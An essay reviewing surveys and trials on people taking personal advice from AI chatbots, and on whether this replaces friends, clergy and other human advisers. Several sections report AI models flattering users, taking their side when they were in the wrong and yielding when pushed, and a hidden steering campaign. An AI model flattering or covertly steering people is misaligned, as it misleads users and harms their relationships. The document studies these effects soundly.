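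Chat transcripts, like surveys, can't show whom people would have asked if they hadn't asked an AI. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. Of these people, 22% mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or websites. The true share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot whom else they have asked. Some said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

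### Who asks AI for advice

Younger adults are much more likely than older ones to take personal questions to a chatbot. Most figures below come from a February survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The row on health reasons comes from the June survey.

| Share of US adults who use chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
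|---|---|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| For at least one of eight health reasons | 44% | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| To get medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| To get news | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| For companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Hardly anyone the retired woman's age uses a chatbot for emotional support. If AI is replacing confidants, it is doing so mainly among adults under 50. That could change, because the share of people aged 65 and over who use chatbots for any purpose rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026.

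The two health rows differ partly because the June survey listed specific reasons, which may have reminded people of occasions they had forgotten. Frequent use is much rarer. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports an October 2025 Pew survey in which 7% of US adults often used chatbots for health information, the lowest figure for any of seven sources.

Few people use AI to check the news so far. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across dozens of countries got news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. About a third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to judge whether a source was reliable, which would be roughly 3% of the public. A trusted local intermediary could answer that kind of question, but many of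 these people would probably have used a search engine before chatbots existed.

A British poll comes closer to measuring replacement, though it is weaker evidence because a price-comparison company published it. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) found that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, and 48% of those trusted its advice at least as much as a friend's or relative's. It also found that 18% of all adults, and 40% of Generation Z, had acted on such advice without a second opinion. These figures don't show that chatbots replaced human advisers, because some of these people might otherwise have acted without any advice.

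### Does talking to AI reduce contact with people?

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest early trials on this question, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or to use one of two kinds of voice chat, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

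People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose friends were away during the study might have both socialised less and chatted more. Average use was also just over five minutes a day, which leaves little time to displace other activities.

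*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The link between chatbot use and time with others was modest, as an increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person.

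Zhang and colleagues measured that time and the later chatbot use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. People may turn to a chatbot after losing touch with friends, or they may lose touch because they use the chatbot. Most users in the study wanted companionship or practical help. Only about 7% of those who kept using chatbots described them as advisers for reflection and support, so the results may not apply to someone who asks AI for advice now and then.

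### Feeling less need to ask a friend

Two trials in 2026 were more directly about advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They compared three versions of the AI. One had no information about the participant, another had access to their earlier conversations, and the third had a profile based on a survey they had filled in beforehand.

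By the end of the five-day trial, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those who used the first two versions had become less comfortable asking all three kinds of people. Those whose AI had a survey profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as they had been at the start. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person than one that draws on a long questionnaire, which makes it a closer substitute for a person. They didn't test this explanation, and the trial had no group without AI, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall in comfort.

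In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery by AI, which researchers usually call sycophancy. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that supported whatever the user thought, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged the user, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

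Participants generally preferred close friends and family to their assigned AI for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering AI than among those with the neutral one. The flattered group were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but spent about as much time with other people. Both groups were getting advice from AI, so these comparisons show the effect of flattery.

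The clearest hint of replacement comes from a shorter experiment in the same paper. Participants named a person they would normally ask about a problem, then discussed the problem with an AI instead. Those who got a flattering AI expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check whether participants went on to talk to the person they had named. Still, someone who feels they have talked enough has less reason to phone a friend, and the friend then has no chance to disagree with the AI.

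None of these trials measured contact with clergy, librarians or other local intermediaries. People usually see a pastor less often than they see their family, so a trial of a few weeks might be too short to detect a change even if researchers looked for one.

### Do people act on what AI tells them?

Many people say they act on AI's advice about their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, which had also received some suggestions.

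People followed advice on serious matters about as readily as advice on trivial ones. More than 60% of people given advice with major or hard-to-reverse consequences, as rated by an automated system, said they had followed it. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow it. A pastor might therefore want to know whether members of the congregation are asking AI about their marriages or debts.

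The advice didn't make people feel better for long. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Nobody in the trial took their problem to a human adviser, so the results can't show whether a friend's advice would have helped more or been easier to ignore.

The trust people report may also be a poor guide to whose advice they will take. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by AI in everyday moral dilemmas. Surveys could therefore keep showing high trust in clergy even as people take more of their moral questions to AI.

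### An adviser who takes your side

A good adviser sometimes has to tell people they are in the wrong, and AI systems have often failed to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but in 51% of cases the models' answer was that the writer was not at fault.

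The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those with the flattering AI ended up more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways, by about half a point. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. Yet participants trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

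Friends flatter too, and a loyal friend who hears only one side of a quarrel might well agree that the other person behaved terribly. The human judges on the forum were strangers with no friendship to protect, so the comparison may make people look more candid than they usually are. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a more candid one, not with a friend. A local intermediary who knows both people involved has an advantage over either AI. For example, a pastor may have heard the husband's version before the wife comes to complain about him.

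Anthropic found flattery in 9% of the conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Across all subjects, the rate was 18% when people argued with the AI and 9% when they didn't, so people can sometimes get the answer they want by insisting. This is worrying for spiritual advice, where often no outside fact can show that the answer was wrong.

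Companies can reduce flattery through training. Anthropic tested newer models on conversations in which older ones had flattered the user. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic ran this test itself, and commercial pressure may encourage flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

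### What happens when the easy questions stop

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, has fallen by more than half since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It was already falling before then, so AI may not be the only cause. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead usually gets an answer faster, but the exchange is private, so nobody else can learn from it or point out errors.

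Mentors could also lose useful information if trainees take their questions to AI. A senior nurse who hears the same basic question from three trainees learns that the training is unclear. A trainee who asks where to find a form may then admit to a mistake with a patient, which would have been much harder to bring up on its own. If AI answers the question about the form, the mentor saves two minutes but may never hear about the mistake.

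Suppose 200 older people each ask their librarian four small questions a year, on subjects such as printing and passwords. In one of every 40 conversations, the visitor also mentions a strange message or phone call, so the librarian hears of about 20 possible scams a year. If people take three quarters of those small questions to AI instead, she hears of about five, unless people make special visits to report the others. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an intermediary could lose most of her chances to help without anyone deciding to stop trusting her.

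The retired woman trusts her librarian because of twenty years of visits to borrow books, none of which involved fraud. A younger person who gets recommendations, directions and technical help from an AI may never form that kind of relationship. This loss would take years to appear, far longer than any of the trials lasted.

AI advisers can also free up mentors' time for difficult conversations by answering routine questions, such as how to reset a password. But those conversations will happen only if people still come to them and employers keep the mentors' jobs once the easy work is gone.

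### The case for asking AI

An AI adviser is available at midnight, will answer the same question five times, and has some knowledge of almost every subject. People can also ask it things they would be ashamed to ask a neighbour. These advantages matter most to people who have nobody else to ask, a group that volunteer programmes struggle to reach. If the library had been closed and the woman had no friends nearby, an AI that told her to hang up would have been far better than nothing.

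AI advice can also help people think more clearly. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults four decisions designed to trigger common errors, such as sticking with a bad plan because of the money already spent on it. AI advice reduced bias in some cases, depending on the type of error and how the AI presented the advice. A friend may be less able to correct such errors, because the friend may share the bias or have suggested the plan.

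Short conversations with AI can also improve people's mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after brief chats on emotional topics than after writing about the same topics in a journal. The experiment did not compare these chats with talking to a person. It measured how people felt at the time, so its result is compatible with the finding by Luettgau and colleagues that advice brought no lasting benefit.

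In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 39% of Americans thought that turning to a chatbot for support does lonely people more harm than good, 19% thought it does more good than harm, and 27% weren't sure. These answers reflect what the public expects, since most respondents have never used a chatbot this way.

### The case against

Estimates of how often AI gives bad personal advice vary widely. In their trial, Luettgau and colleagues judged only 0.09% of the AI's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter they had added, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one. But in the Uswitch poll, 23% of AI users said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem, such as losing money or a health scare. The trial covered a single supervised conversation, mostly about everyday matters, while the poll covered every use people could remember and relied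 on their own judgment of what had gone wrong. The real rate for ordinary users probably lies between the two.

Correct advice can also be dangerous if it doesn't fit the situation. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a research project on security, fraud and abuse, argues that an answer must suit a person's circumstances and lead to steps that are safe for them to take. Changing all your passwords may be sound general advice, but if a woman's partner is monitoring her phone, he may notice the change and become violent. A friend who knows the partner might see that danger without being told, while an AI would have to ask.

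A company could also instruct its AI adviser to favour certain products or political views. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a hidden campaign about basic income had little effect, partly because the subject rarely came up. An adviser has more opportunities, because people ask it about their savings, medicines and holidays. This suggests that steering would be more effective on the subjects where people rely on AI most. That is an inference, because nobody in the experiment was asking the chatbot for advice about basic income.

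AI advice creates a different risk because many people consult the same model. A librarian's bad advice affects the people who visit that library, but if a popular AI model is wrong about a medicine, everyone who asks about it may get the same wrong answer. Their friends may then confirm the mistake because they asked the same model.

Suppose a million people each discuss a question with one friend. Each person and each friend has a 10% chance of being wrong on their own, and their mistakes are independent. About 100,000 of the million are wrong, but in about 90,000 of these cases the friend is right and can correct them. In the other 10,000 or so, the friend is wrong too, and neither notices the mistake.

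Now suppose everyone asks the same AI, which is wrong only 4% of the time, and believes what it tells them. On average, 40,000 people start out wrong, which is fewer than before. But four times as many stay wrong after talking to a friend, because the friend has always made the same mistake. The errors also come all at once, with all million people wrong on four of every 100 questions and nobody wrong on the rest.

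A mistake that many people get from the same AI model is in one respect easier to fix than one they get from different friends, because the company can correct the model once for everybody. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and people who don't use AI, or who use a different model, are especially useful for this.

### Designs that send people back to each other

The best-tested way to protect human relationships is to make AI less flattering. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the neutral AI kept a stronger preference for advice from friends and family and were more satisfied with their social lives than people who used the flattering one. Letting users choose the AI's style would probably not protect these relationships, since most users chose the flattering one.

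Results from Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI might also do less harm if it feels less like a person. The version with a memory reduced people's comfort with asking friends and experts, but the version with a survey profile didn't. The researchers didn't design the profile to protect friendships, though, and most people would find it inconvenient if their AI adviser forgot everything they had told it. Repeating the experiment with a group that has no AI would be worthwhile before anyone builds a product around this result.

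A more ambitious design would refer people to someone they know. During setup, the AI could ask users whom they would call about money, health or a family crisis. If a user later asked about moving their savings, the AI could suggest calling the person they named for money questions and offer to draft a message. This is more specific than the usual recommendation to see a professional, which is little help to someone who can't afford one. Anthropic reports that Claude recommends human guidance on high-stakes questions, but it can't tell from its transcripts whether anyone takes the suggestion.

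Referring users to someone they trust also has risks. The person a user names may be a relative who is stealing from them, so users should be able to name more than one person and change the list privately. A manipulative AI could also choose the friend most likely to agree with it. And if suggestions to call someone appear too often, users will learn to ignore them, as the clinicians in Nairobi did with many of their AI tool's warnings.

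A friend could also join the conversation. If a man asks an AI about an investment that his new girlfriend recommended, his sister could read the exchange and add that he has never met the girlfriend. The AI's answer might then change completely. But people who ask an AI because they are ashamed of the subject won't want a friend involved, and a friend who reads the AI's answer may simply accept it. It would help if the friend gave an opinion before seeing that answer.

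None of the trials described here tested referral to a named person or shared conversations. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial in the United States whose format researchers could adapt. The trial is of a well-being app for students, in which a chatbot talks to users and then recommends short activities. A similar trial could give one group an AI adviser that suggests calling a named person, a second group the same AI without those suggestions, and a third group no AI adviser. Comparing the second and third groups would show how many conversations with people the AI replaces, and comparing the first and second would show how many the suggestions restore.

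Researchers should interview the friends whom users name, as well as the users. A user may report having "talked to Anna" after only sending her a message the AI wrote. Anna would know whether they had really talked, and whether she had heard enough to be able to disagree.
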